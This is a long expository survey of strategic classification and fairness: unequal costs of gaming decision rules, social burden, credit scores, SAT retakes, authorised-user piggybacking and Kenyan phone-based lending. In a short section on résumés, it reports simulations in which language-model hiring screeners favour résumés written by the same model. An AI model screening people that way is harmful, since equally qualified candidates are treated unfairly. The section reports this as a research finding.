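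Let F_L(l) be the share of the lower-scoring group's qualified members whose outcome likelihood is at most l, and F_H(l) the same share in the higher-scoring group. The disadvantage in features means that F_L(l) is greater than F_H(l) at every l between 0 and 1. By Theorem 4.1, the gap (the lower-scoring group's burden minus the higher-scoring group's) is then positive and grows with the cut-off.

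The reason is easiest to see when costs are linear, at α per unit of likelihood. A small increase in the cut-off τ makes acceptance more expensive for every qualified person below it and for nobody else. More of the lower-scoring group's qualified members are below it, so that group's burden grows faster. Adding up the differences from 0 to τ gives

G(τ) = α ∫₀^τ [F_L(l) − F_H(l)] dl

The integral is the area between the two groups' cumulative curves up to the cut-off τ, and every increase in τ adds to it. Milli and colleagues prove the theorem for a wider class of costs, in which the saving from starting slightly higher does not shrink as the cut-off rises.

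They expect the two disadvantages to compound, but their theorems do not cover a group with both. The effects do compound when costs are linear. If the lower-scoring group's costs are also κ times as high, κ multiplies F_L in the formula and the gap widens.

The gap between groups can be small even when both have high burdens. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) found this in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, a study of recourse, meaning the steps that a rejected person can take to reverse a decision. They trained classifiers on a standard income dataset and compared racial groups, measuring cost by how far people would have to change their features. With one method of recommending changes, an ordinary classifier produced a gap of only 0.03, but the worst-off group had a burden of 4.56. Giving extra weight in training to people with high burdens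 widened the gap to 0.85, but without any loss of accuracy it reduced the burden on both groups, with the worst falling to 3.01. In the setting of Theorem 4.2, the gap cannot widen while A's burden falls, because the gap is a fixed multiple of that burden.

### Credit scores of Black and white borrowers

Milli and colleagues illustrate both kinds of disadvantage with 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of about 58 on this scale for a prime-rate loan. The data also cover repayment over the following 18 to 24 months, and borrowers count as qualified if they never went 90 days or more without paying a debt in that period.

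The probability of repayment rises with the score, which satisfies the model's assumption. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and the order of the cumulative curves satisfies the condition in Theorem 4.1. When a lender raises the cut-off, a larger share of creditworthy Black borrowers than of creditworthy white borrowers therefore falls below it.

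To turn scores into burdens, the researchers assumed that each additional point costs a fixed amount, α, and tried a range of values. The social gap grew with the cut-off at every value of α, and grew faster when α was larger. When they assumed that a point costs Black borrowers κ times as much, the gap grew faster still. They argued that costs differ because the wage gap between Black and white workers makes it harder for Black borrowers to pay down debt by earning more.

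This study uses real score distributions but assumes the adjustment costs. Creditworthy Black borrowers start with lower scores in the data, but the data don't include the cost of gaining a point, so the size of the gap depends entirely on the chosen values of α and κ. Given linear costs, the gap necessarily grows as the cut-off rises. The model also treats the recorded scores as original features, although some borrowers had presumably already taken steps to raise them.

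Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, tested every whole-number cut-off from 1 to 100 on about 116,000 white and 16,000 Black borrowers' scores from the same source. They assumed a cost of 1 per point for everyone. No single cut-off gave Black borrowers the lower burden, whether the average covered all borrowers or only those who repaid. (Their formal definition of social burden uses the cost of a person's best response, but their results count the full distance to the cut-off for everyone below it, as Milli and colleagues' measure does.)

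### What people must pay and what they do pay

Braverman and Garg count only what qualified people actually spend, which they call the cost of strategy:

C(f) = Σ π(x) · h(x) · c(x, Δ_f(x))

Here π(x) is the share of the population that starts at x, h(x) is the probability that such a person is qualified, and Δ_f(x) is the feature they present after responding to the classifier. The sum runs over the whole population, so the table below divides it by the share who are qualified, to make it comparable with social burden.

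| Published cut-off | Burden, A | Spending, A | Burden, B | Spending, B | Qualified B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 20% |

For A, the two measures agree throughout this range, because every qualified member who needs to adjust does so. For B, they differ at cut-offs above 0.6. At a cut-off of 0.7, qualified members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.6 give up and spend nothing. Those who start between 0.6 and 0.7 spend 0.5 on average and make up a fifth of B's qualified members, so the average across all of B's qualified members is 0.1. Judged by spending, A is worse off than B at any cut-off from about 0.64 to 0.7, even though all of A's qualified members are accepted and some of B's are not.

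Braverman and Garg recognise that a group with higher costs need not have a higher cost of strategy. They defend their measure by arguing that it isolates the effort caused by gaming. Social burden can be high because some qualified people have features far below even the ideal cut-off, such as borrowers who would repay but have very low scores. A lender would reject these borrowers even if nobody gamed, and Braverman and Garg attribute that to the score's failure to show who is qualified. The running example has no such people, since its score identifies qualified people perfectly, but the credit data contain many. One way to meet this objection to social burden would be to measure only how much the burden increases when the decision-maker raises the cut-off from τ₀.

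Milli and colleagues prefer social burden because it requires fewer assumptions about behaviour. To calculate spending, one has to know who will adjust and by how much. The model assumes that everyone responds optimally, which Milli and colleagues doubt. Social burden measures the cost of reaching the cut-off, which doesn't depend on whether or how well people respond.

Spending is also misleading on its own, since a cut-off so high that nobody tries to reach it would reduce spending to zero. Braverman and Garg avoid this by subtracting spending from accuracy and calling the result efficiency, so that wrongly rejecting people counts against a classifier. With equal groups in the running example, efficiency is 0.9125 at a cut-off of 0.6 and 0.875 at 0.7, so the lower cut-off is better by this measure, as it is by social burden. The two measures disagree mainly when used to compare groups,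 and burden is better for that purpose because it does not count giving up as a saving.

A third measure, which Milli and colleagues call social utility, is the average payoff of qualified people, counting rejection as well as the cost of adjusting features. Their trade-off still holds under this measure, because raising the cut-off never increases anyone's payoff. They acknowledge that their result about the gap between groups becomes weaker. The disadvantaged group still does no better than the other, but the gap need not grow as the cut-off rises.

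In the running example, the average payoff for qualified members of A is 0.95 at a cut-off of 0.6, 0.8 at 0.7 and 0.6 at 0.8. For B it is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The difference between the groups doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 and then stops growing. It would disappear if all the qualified people started between 0.5 and 0.6 and the cut-off were 0.9, because the cut-off would be out of reach for both groups and everyone's payoff would be zero. The gap in social burden would keep widening, because it includes costs that nobody in either group would choose to incur.

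## Evidence that adjustment costs differ between groups

The theorems assume that raising a feature costs one group more than another. Even in their study of real credit scores, Milli and colleagues had to assume what an extra point costs Black and white borrowers. The evidence on real costs comes from phone use, admissions tests, credit records and job applications. It mostly shows who adjusts and includes very little about how much adjusting costs them.

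A low rate of adjustment in a group can mean that its members face high adjustment costs, or just that few of them start close enough to the cut-off for adjusting to be worthwhile. In the running example, with a published cut-off of 0.65, 20% of group A and 10% of group B raise their scores, because B's costs are twice as high. The percentages would be the same if both groups had A's costs but the share of members starting between 0.45 and 0.65 were half as large in B as in A. Neither the costs nor the rates show which group suffers more wrong decisions, because that also depends on who was qualified to begin with.

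### Paying people to change how they use their phones

The most direct measurement of costs comes from Kenya, where about 27% of adults had an outstanding "digital credit" loan at the time of the study. Digital lenders use an app to record how applicants use their phones, and they lend to people whose habits suggest they will repay. Borrowers have learned to adjust their behavior in response. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

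In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) set out to measure what it costs people to change such habits. Financial regulations barred them from lending to their subjects, so they built an app that monitored phones in the same way but paid small cash rewards. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. The app extracted more than 1,000 features from each phone, such as the timing of calls and texts, but did not record what people said or wrote.

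For the first few weeks, the app offered no reward for any particular behaviour, which showed how each person normally used their phone. It then offered randomly chosen participants a payment for changing one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call that week. The researchers inferred the cost of changing a behaviour from how much the payment changed it.

They assumed that the cost rises with the square of the change, so each further unit costs more than the last. People then continue until one more unit would cost as much as it pays, and their behaviour settles at

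x + β/c

Here x is the person's normal behaviour, β is the payment per unit, and c measures how steeply the cost rises. Suppose paying 12 shillings per call leads to three extra calls a week, while paying 12 shillings per text leads to twelve extra texts. Then c is 4 for calls and 1 for texts. The full model has many behaviours and allows paying for one to change another.

The estimates were much as one would expect. People could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, and their texts more easily than their calls, which cost more to make. Simple features, such as average call length, were easier to change than complex ones, such as variation in call length.

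The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use led the app to classify them as, for example, high earners. When participants knew the rule, the predictive performance of standard methods fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a method that took the estimated costs into account. Performance was modest to begin with, as phone use explained between 2% and 15% of the variation in characteristics such as income and intelligence-test results. In this experiment, real people gamed a published rule and made it less accurate, whereas in the other experiments researchers simulated people's responses.

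These results concern differences between features. Björkegren and colleagues model differences between people by dividing c by a number they call gaming ability. Someone with twice the gaming ability faces half the cost for every behaviour, so two people's costs always have the same ratio, as the two groups' costs do in Milli and colleagues' theorem. Gaming ability depends partly on survey answers, such as how tech-savvy participants said they were, and partly on a remainder specific to each person. To limit the effect of noise and outliers, the researchers multiplied each estimated remainder by 0.005, which removed nearly all the individual variation that the survey didn't explain. Their main findings compare behaviours and methods of prediction, not the costs of richer and poorer participants.

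Even a measured difference in costs between groups could not be used directly in the theory, partly because the experiment measures cost against cash. Twelve shillings are worth more to a poor participant than to a rich one, so the poor participant might make more extra calls and appear to have lower costs. In the theory, costs are relative to the value of acceptance. A loan might also be worth more to the poorer person, but not necessarily in the same proportion.

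The other is that the app paid by the unit in the weeks used to estimate costs, whereas acceptance is all or nothing. When costs rise with the square of the change, doubling them halves a person's response to a payment per unit but shortens their reach by only 29%. If costs in the running example took this form and A's reach were still 0.2, B's would be about 0.14 instead of 0.1. The cut-offs that make no errors would then be 0.7 for A and 0.64 for B, so a single rule for both groups would risk errors over a narrower range.

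The sample also excludes some of the people who would probably find adjustment hardest. Participants had to own a smartphone, travel to a research centre in Nairobi and agree to let an app monitor them.

### Retaking the SAT

Students who are unhappy with their SAT scores can retake the test. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2019) found in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* that only half of test-takers do so, and that the rate is even lower among students from low-income families and from underrepresented minorities. They also had to measure the effect of a retake to find out whether this difference in how many people adjust matters.

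Goodman and colleagues estimated the effect of retaking the test by comparing students who scored just below a round number with those who scored at or just above it. Comparing students who retake with those who don't would be misleading, because students who retake may be more ambitious or have more help. A student with 1190 is almost identical to one with 1200, but noticeably more likely to retake, because people dislike scores just below a round number. If students just below the round number also have better final scores and higher college enrolment, the extra retakes are the likely cause. Dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in the retake rate gives the effect of a retake on the students whom the round number prompted to try again.

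In a 2018 version of the paper, Goodman and colleagues used data on millions of test-takers to estimate that one retake raises the score relevant to admissions by 0.3 standard deviations on average. On a bell curve, that would move a student in the middle past about 12% of test-takers. Retaking also increased enrolment at four-year colleges, particularly among low-income and minority students. Goodman and colleagues calculated that equal retake rates could close up to 10% of the enrolment gap between income groups and up to 7% of the gap between racial groups.

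Low-income students retake the test less often than higher-income students, even though retaking does more to raise their chances of enrolling in college. If they weighed costs and benefits as the model assumes, this would suggest that a retake costs them more relative to what college is worth to them. The cost could include the fee, the journey to the test centre, preparation time and a day's lost wages.

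But the design itself casts doubt on that assumption. Someone with 1190 has about as much to gain from another attempt as someone with 1200, unless a college sets its cut-off at 1200. If the ten points still affect whether students retake the test, at least some students are not weighing costs and benefits as the model assumes. Low-income students may not know how much a retake would help. This makes little practical difference to the decision-maker, since a group that underestimates the benefit will have a short reach, just like a group that faces a high cost. It does matter for the remedy, because information would help students who underestimate the benefit, while those who face a high cost would need money.

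The results also don't show how colleges' errors differ between groups. A student who enrols thanks to a retake may graduate or drop out, and only a student who could have completed the degree was at risk of being a false negative. As with test preparation, it is also unclear how much a higher second score reflects gaming, and some students are just luckier the second time.

### Borrowing someone else's credit history

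In the United States, a credit-card holder can add another person to the account as an authorised user, who may use the card but is not liable for the debt. The account's history then appears on that person's credit record, including the years before they joined. This affects scores largely because of rules that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced in the 1970s to protect married women. The rules require lenders that use credit history to consider an applicant's authorised-user accounts if the account holder is the applicant's spouse. Since credit records generally don't show whether an authorised user is married to the account holder, scoring models have traditionally treated all authorised users alike.

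In 2007 companies began to sell this advantage. For a fee, they found a stranger with a good account who would add the customer to it. The customer got the account's history but not the card or its number. This practice, known as piggybacking, is almost pure gaming. By contrast, a parent who adds a teenager to a card may also be teaching them to manage credit, which could be an improvement.

Researchers have recorded who is an authorized user on someone else's credit account, but not what people gave up to become one. The cost probably depends on family background. Someone whose parents have an old, well-kept account can be added to it for free, while someone whose parents have poor credit has to pay a company or go without.

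Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, analysed 232,467 credit records from 2003, linked to each person's race, age and marital status. More than a third of people overall were authorised users on at least one account, but only 19.9% of Black people were. Under-30s and single people were also less likely to be authorised users.

Being an authorised user on someone else's account made hardly any difference to most people's credit scores. Avery and colleagues recalculated each authorised user's score without these accounts, on a scale where a score of 60 means being ahead of 60% of the population. The accounts had raised scores by 0.49 points on average, and the median change was zero. People with short credit histories or very few accounts of their own gained about 5 points.

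They then simulated how much a person could gain by joining an ideal account, which was 16 years old and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

| Borrowers | Average gain from joining the ideal account | Share of subprime borrowers who rise to near-prime |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 points | more than 25% |
| No more than two accounts of their own | 19.4 points | 46.8% |
| Two or more recent delinquencies | – | 7.9% |

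Lenders call high-risk borrowers "subprime" and moderately risky borrowers "near-prime." People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained the most, 22.4 points on average. Differences between demographic groups were small. This means the same account would help people of different races about equally, and any racial inequality comes mainly from who can get a good account.

Figures on young people support that explanation. In records studied by the Federal Reserve (2022), 3.7% of young borrowers first appeared with a credit card that someone else had cosigned. Compared with other new borrowers, they had parents with higher credit scores and lived in richer neighbourhoods. (A cosigner, unlike an authorised user, is liable for the debt.)

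Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Black and Hispanic young adults were half as likely as white ones to be authorised users. When the researchers reweighted the Black population so that its authorised-user histories matched those of the white population, the gap in credit scores between the two groups shrank by 12%. The same exercise reduced the gap between people from richer and poorer families by 19%. Bakker and colleagues regard both figures as upper limits, because people with authorised-user accounts tend to have other advantages.

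Missed payments explained a further 65% of the racial gap and 66% of the gap by parental income. In the model's terms, original features account for most of the difference in scores, and unequal access to this form of adjustment accounts for much less.

### Résumés written with language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it easy to rewrite a job application, and some employers use the same systems to screen applications. In hiring simulations described in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), most of the models chose résumés they had written over equivalent ones written by people. Candidates who used the screener's own model were about 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written résumés. If 20% of the candidates with human-written résumés were shortlisted, about 25–32% of those who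 used the screener's model would be. The models less consistently chose their own text over another model's.

A candidate doesn't become better at the job by having a chatbot rewrite an accurate résumé, so any advantage from the rewrite is a reward for gaming. The rewrite takes a few minutes for someone who already uses the right model. Finding out which model that is may be the bigger obstacle, since employers have little reason to announce it. Applicants with friends in the industry might know, while others would have to guess or send several versions.

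This gives some reason to think that costs could differ between groups, but the simulations did not measure this. They compared types of résumé rather than richer and poorer applicants, and they did not involve anyone deciding whether to use a model. They do show that adjusting a résumé helps, so equally qualified candidates have different chances of acceptance depending on whether they adjust. Whether this produces different errors in different groups depends on who uses these tools and which ones they choose.

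### Whether the errors follow the predicted pattern

Hu and colleagues predict false positives in the low-cost group and false negatives in the high-cost group. No study appears to have observed this full pattern, either in a deployed system or in a laboratory. The closest findings concern credit, and they support some parts of the prediction better than others.

The evidence is strongest for false positives among people who adjust. Money (2026) reports on research at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison that used 16 years of credit data. Young adults who had been authorised users on relatives' cards had credit scores about 30 points higher than others their age. But they were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind on a debt than people who had reached the same score without this help. For those who had gained a long credit history from a relative's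 card, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Their scores eventually fell, but many already had loans by then. They had been 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage.

The model predicts this when people game a score, because those who raised their score to a given level are less reliable than those who started at that level. However, the comparison is between people who had help and people who didn't, not between a low-cost and a high-cost group. It also leaves out reliable borrowers whom lenders rejected because they had no relative to help them.

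Avery and colleagues' scoring model predicted repayment slightly better with authorised-user accounts than without them, and the improvement was larger for people with few accounts of their own. Authorised users also had better scores on a commercial measure that excluded those accounts. Being added to a good account therefore seems to be some evidence of a person's reliability, even if the score gives it too much weight. Björkegren and colleagues similarly found in simulations that gaming could make predictions more accurate if the people who found it easiest were also the ones the decision-maker wanted to select.

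Comparisons between racial and income groups contradict one part of the prediction. In the running example, the unqualified people at the published cut-off all come from the low-cost group, so members of that group should be less reliable than others with the same score. Bakker and colleagues found the reverse. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white borrowers. The figures were 54% for people from the poorest fifth of families and 43% for the richest fifth. If Black and poorer borrowers are the high-cost group, any effect of gaming is far too small to outweigh other differences in repayment. The largest gap between authorised users and others with the same score was 1.9 percentage points, while the racial gap at 650 was 14 percentage points in the opposite direction.

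The 2025 version of Bakker and colleagues' paper compares the credit scores of people who did not fall seriously behind on any debt in the four years after they were scored. Black borrowers' scores were 71 points lower on average than white borrowers', and people from the poorest fifth of families scored about 76 points lower than those from the richest fifth. A single cut-off would therefore tend to reject a larger share of the reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged groups. This pattern also seems to support Hu and colleagues' theory, which predicts it.

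But this can happen without any gaming, because repayment rates differ. In a hypothetical example, a lender sorts people into a high band, where 80% will repay, and a low band, where 40% will. Each band's repayment rate is the same in both groups, nobody can change bands, and the lender accepts only the high band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group in the high band | 75% | 25% |
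| Share of the group who would repay | 70% | 50% |
| Share of those who would repay whom the lender rejects | 14% | 60% |
| Share of those who would default whom the lender accepts | 50% | 10% |

The errors go in the directions the theory predicts, even though adjustment costs play no part. To explain this, Bakker and colleagues cite a general result that when groups repay at different rates, no score can both imply the same chance of repayment in every group and treat reliable borrowers alike across groups, unless it predicts repayment perfectly.

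A convincing test would therefore have to measure how errors change once people can respond to a rule. In the running example, a cut-off of 0.65 that nobody knew about would reject 30% of the qualified people in each group and accept no unqualified people. Once people knew about it, the same cut-off would reject none of A's qualified members and 10% of B's, and accept 10% of A's unqualified members. The two groups' errors were identical before anyone adjusted, so differences in their original features cannot explain the later difference in errors.

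Lenders' records are poorly suited to such a test, since a lender doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The Kenyan experiment avoids that problem because Björkegren and colleagues surveyed every participant about the characteristics that the app would later try to predict. They also observed behaviour before and after offering rewards. A similar experiment could count both types of error separately for groups with high and low estimated costs. A laboratory experiment could assign the costs at random, which would show whether unequal costs cause the predicted errors, though not how unequal costs are outside the laboratory.

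## What the results assume, and what changes without each assumption

Since no study appears to have observed the full pattern of errors, the case for it rests largely on theory. The theory has four premises:

1. Adjusting a feature is always gaming, so it never makes anyone more qualified.
2. No adjustment costs group A more than it costs group B, and members of B don't need a higher original score than members of A to count as qualified.
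3. Everyone knows the rule and makes the best possible response to it.
4. The decision-maker knows what adjustments cost each group, and she cares only about her errors.

If all four assumptions hold, a single rule can make only false positives in group A and only false negatives in group B. None of the assumptions is exactly true of college admissions or lending.

### When adjustment makes people more qualified

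Hu and colleagues think unequal access is still harmful when people become more qualified by adjusting their features. They think such cases may be even more troubling, because inequality can deepen while appearing justified.

Suppose that, in the running example, a quarter of every gain in score is real. Someone who goes from 0.45 to 0.65 then has a true score of 0.5, just enough to be qualified. The decision-maker needs a smaller margin against gaming by A, so the lowest cut-off that produces no false positives in A falls from 0.7 to 0.65. The highest cut-off that produces no false negatives in B is still 0.6.

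| Share of each gain that is real | Lowest cut-off with no false positives in A | Highest cut-off with no false negatives in B | Qualified members of A after adjusting to 0.6 | Qualified members of B after adjusting to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 0.65 | 0.6 | 53% | 50% |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| All | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60% | 50% |

If half of each gain is real, a cut-off of 0.6 makes no errors in either group. But 60% of A are now qualified, compared with only 50% of B, although the groups started level. An audit that only counted errors would miss this difference. Members of B who start between 0.4 and 0.5 would have become qualified if they had faced A's costs.

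To choose a cut-off this way, the decision-maker has to know which people will be qualified after they respond to it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* points out that she cannot observe this before she applies the cut-off.

How much of a gain in someone's features reflects real improvement depends partly on the classifier's rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks. In one version, a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to each mark, while a unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test mark and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, cheating adds 2.4 to the grade and studying adds 2, so the student cheats. If the two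 marks count equally, cheating and copying each add only 1.5, so the student studies.

The teacher can find weights that make studying the best choice exactly when

s_T/c_T + s_H/c_H ≥ 1

Here s_T and s_H are what a unit of studying adds to the test and homework marks, c_T is what a unit of cheating adds to the test mark, and c_H is what a unit of copying adds to the homework mark. The sum is the effort it would take to match one unit of studying by cheating and copying. In the example it is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If it were less than 1, the student could get the same marks with less effort by cheating and copying instead of studying, whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any grading scheme that rewards higher marks can bring about a particular mix of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can do it too.

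Their model has only one student, but gaming may work better for some groups than for others. Suppose private tutors teach members of A test-taking tricks that add 8 per unit of effort, while the tricks available to members of B add only 3. A's sum is then 2/8 + 2/3 = 0.92, so no weights will get A's members to put all their effort into studying. Equal weights still work for B. Under the same grading scheme, B's members learn the material while A's members game the test and get higher grades, and the false positives in A remain.

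In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let people choose between gaming and improvement, each of which changes their score by a partly random amount. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score more. People just below the cut-off choose gaming, since they need only a small gain. People further down choose improvement unless its cost is too high, in which case nobody chooses it. They prove that, under some conditions on costs and scores, a decision-maker who anticipates these responses publishes a higher cut-off, and that this leads more people to improve if the cost of improvement is low enough. The higher cut-off still burdens qualified people, as in Milli and colleagues' model, but here it also has a benefit. By the same logic, lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group can weaken its members' incentive to improve.

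Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's simulations with credit-score data for Black and white borrowers mostly agree with the theory, but the gains they assume from improvement look too large. They cite evidence that improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, and they enter this as 0.45 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the points are on the usual scale of 300 to 850, a gain of 45 is only about 8% of the range. With gains that small, probably far fewer people could realistically gain acceptance by improving.

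They also give both groups the same costs and leave unequal costs to future work. A hypothetical case suggests that unequal costs could reverse the usual pattern. Suppose gaming costs everyone 0.2 and raises their score by 0 to 0.3, with every amount equally likely. Improvement raises it by 0.2 to 0.6, also with equal likelihood, and makes the person qualified, but it costs 0.3 in group A and 0.9 in group B. For someone who is 0.1 below the cut-off, gaming works two times out of three and has an expected payoff of 0.47. Improvement is certain to work, with a payoff of 0.7 for a member of A and 0.1 for a member of B. Members of A choose gaming only within 0.03 of the cut-off, and improvement between 0.03 and 0.48 below it. Members of B choose gaming within 0.24 of the cut-off and never choose improvement. Most of the unqualified people who get in would therefore come from B.

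People may also decide whether to become qualified before they know what features they will have. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019), Liu, Wilson and colleagues assume that a person invests in a qualification if

w(TPR − FPR) > C

Here w is the value of acceptance and C is the cost of the investment. TPR and FPR are the shares of qualified and unqualified people in the person's group whom the rule accepts. False positives weaken the incentive to invest just as false negatives do, because someone who would be accepted anyway has less to gain from becoming qualified. In the running example, TPR − FPR is 1 for A and 0.8 for B at a cut-off of 0.7, but 0.8 for A and 1 for B at 0.6, so the decision-maker's choice of cut-off affects which group has more reason to invest.

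In Liu and colleagues' model, the decision maker updates the rule after people respond to it. They consider two equally large groups in which qualified people have different features, so a rule that is perfect for one group makes errors in the other. If the decision maker gains more from accepting a qualified person than she loses by accepting an unqualified one, she fits the rule to the group with more qualified members, which encourages that group to invest even more in becoming qualified. When investment costs are the same in both groups, either can end up favoured, depending on where they start. The groups can also invest equally in equilibrium, but any small disturbance ends that equilibrium.

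If investment costs are sufficiently higher in one group than in the other, the only remaining equilibrium is the one that favours the low-cost group. Suppose that w is 0.5, that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 2 in B, and that a rule fitted to one group misjudges 10% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified people in the other. With the rule fitted to A, 50% of A and 20% of B invest. With the rule fitted to B, 40% of A and only 25% of B would invest, so the decision-maker would switch back to A's rule. Under A's rule, all her errors are in B, but most are false positives, because she accepts 10% of the 80% who are unqualified and rejects 10% of the 20% who are qualified.

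The predicted differences in error shrink as more of the adjustment reflects real improvement in qualifications, and they can reverse if real improvement is harder for group B. In both cases, the inequality shifts from the classifier's decisions to the groups' qualifications.

### When each group has a feature it can raise more cheaply

Hu and colleagues justify their cost condition on the grounds that some groups are systematically disadvantaged at a task. The condition is plausible when the groups differ in wealth, but less so when one group is school-leavers and the other is people returning to education after years of work. School-leavers may find it easier to prepare for a test, while the older applicants may find it easier to build a portfolio.

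Suppose a college takes a weighted sum of a test score and a portfolio score, each from 0 to 1. Raising the test score by a full unit costs members of group A 3 and members of group B 6, while raising the portfolio score by a full unit costs A 6 and B 3. Assume that each applicant's two original scores are equal, so that the weights don't affect anyone's original total, and that people are qualified from 0.5 upwards. As in Hu and colleagues' model, each group raises whichever score adds more to its total per unit of cost.

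| Weight on the test | Reach of A | Reach of B | Error-free cut-off for A | Error-free cut-off for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

When the test has a weight of 80%, a published cut-off of 0.7 accepts 13% of A's unqualified members and rejects 13% of B's qualified members. When the test has a weight of 20%, the same cut-off produces the same error rates with the groups reversed. With equal weights, A works on the test, B works on the portfolio, and a cut-off of about 0.67 makes no errors in either group.

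The weights that equalise the groups' reach are not always the most informative ones. If the test predicted much better than the portfolio who would manage the degree, giving the portfolio half the weight would introduce new errors. The college would then have to choose between measuring applicants well and giving the groups equal chances to game the score. Milli and colleagues' result about the social gap doesn't apply here, because it requires the ratio between the two groups' costs to be the same for every adjustment.

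The premise also assumes that B's true cut-off is no higher than A's. This fails if the score overstates how well prepared B's members are, and if the overstatement is large enough, the errors change direction even though B has the higher costs. Suppose members of B in the running example are qualified only from 0.65 upwards. The error-free cut-offs are then 0.7 for A and 0.75 for B. A published cut-off of 0.72 wrongly rejects members of A who start between 0.5 and 0.52, and wrongly accepts members of B who start between 0.62 and 0.65.

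Without this premise, then, the errors can still run in opposite directions, but higher costs no longer determine which group gets which kind.

### When people misjudge the rule

Not knowing the classifier's rule can limit how far a group adjusts its features, just as high costs can. But someone who misjudges the rule can also bear the cost of adjusting and still be rejected, whereas someone who faces high costs at least knows what they are giving up.

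Suppose that raising a score costs 5 per unit in both groups, so everyone's reach is 0.2, and that the published cut-off is 0.7. If everyone knows the cut-off, there are no errors. If members of B believe it is 0.75, those who start between 0.5 and 0.55 think it is out of reach and don't try, so the decision-maker rejects 10% of B's qualified members. If they believe it is 0.65, those who start between 0.45 and 0.65 raise their scores only to 0.65, and those between 0.65 and 0.7 leave theirs unchanged. They all miss the actual cut-off, so the decision-maker rejects 40% of B's qualified members, although their costs are no higher than A's.

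The pattern can reverse if members of the low-cost group, rather than the high-cost group, misjudge the rule. For example, with the original costs, if members of A believe the cut-off is 0.6 when it is actually 0.65, the decision-maker rejects 30% of A's qualified members and 10% of B's.

Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, study people who cannot see the rule and infer it from the scores of friends and acquaintances. The rule is a weighted sum of features, and adjusting them can change a person's true quality. If everyone in a group has the same value for a feature, they cannot learn from one another's scores how much it counts, so they don't adjust it.

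A decision-maker who wants people to improve has to allow for differences in which features each group knows about. In one example, two features have a true weight of 2/3 each, and each is known to only one group. Both groups know about a third feature, which has a true weight of 1/3. Using the true weights produces a total improvement of 1.11. Weighting all three features equally produces 1.15, because both groups respond to the third feature, even though it matters least.

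Bechavod and colleagues prove that when costs are equal, the gap between the groups' improvements is no larger than a measure of how differently the groups see the true weights. This limit can be well above the actual gap. In simulations with Taiwanese credit data, the limit was about 0.5 whether they divided people by age or by education, but the gap was 0.34 by age and only 0.05 by education. They estimated what people knew from how much the features varied within each group, rather than observing it directly.

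In their model, unequal costs can leave a group worse off than it was before, but unequal knowledge alone never does. In one of their examples, only the second of two features affects true quality, and neither group has lower costs for every change. For one group, lowering the first feature makes it easier to raise the second, so the decision-maker penalises the first feature. For the other group, the two features tend to fall together, so the penalty reduces its members' true quality. The decision-maker wants to maximise total improvement, and she chooses this rule because the first group gains 13 times as much as the second loses. The second group would still lose, though less, if everyone knew the whole rule. Such losses cannot happen if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's.

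In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025), Avasarala, Wang and Ziani ask how much the decision-maker should reveal about its rule. People see the rule's weights with random noise added, and less noise means more disclosure. The noise is in what people know about the rule, not in their features. Some people treat the noisy weights as the true ones. Others combine them with their prior beliefs, and rely on them less the noisier they are.

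Their results are easiest to follow with a single feature. Let its true weight be θ, and let raising it by d cost (a/2)d², where a is lower for group A. People who take the signal at face value have an average payoff of

(θ² − σ²)/2a

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table applies their model with θ = 1, a = 1 for A and a = 2 for B. The people who update start with beliefs that are correct on average and have a standard deviation of 1.

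| Noise (σ) | A, at face value | B, at face value | A, updating | B, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −1.50 | −0.75 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
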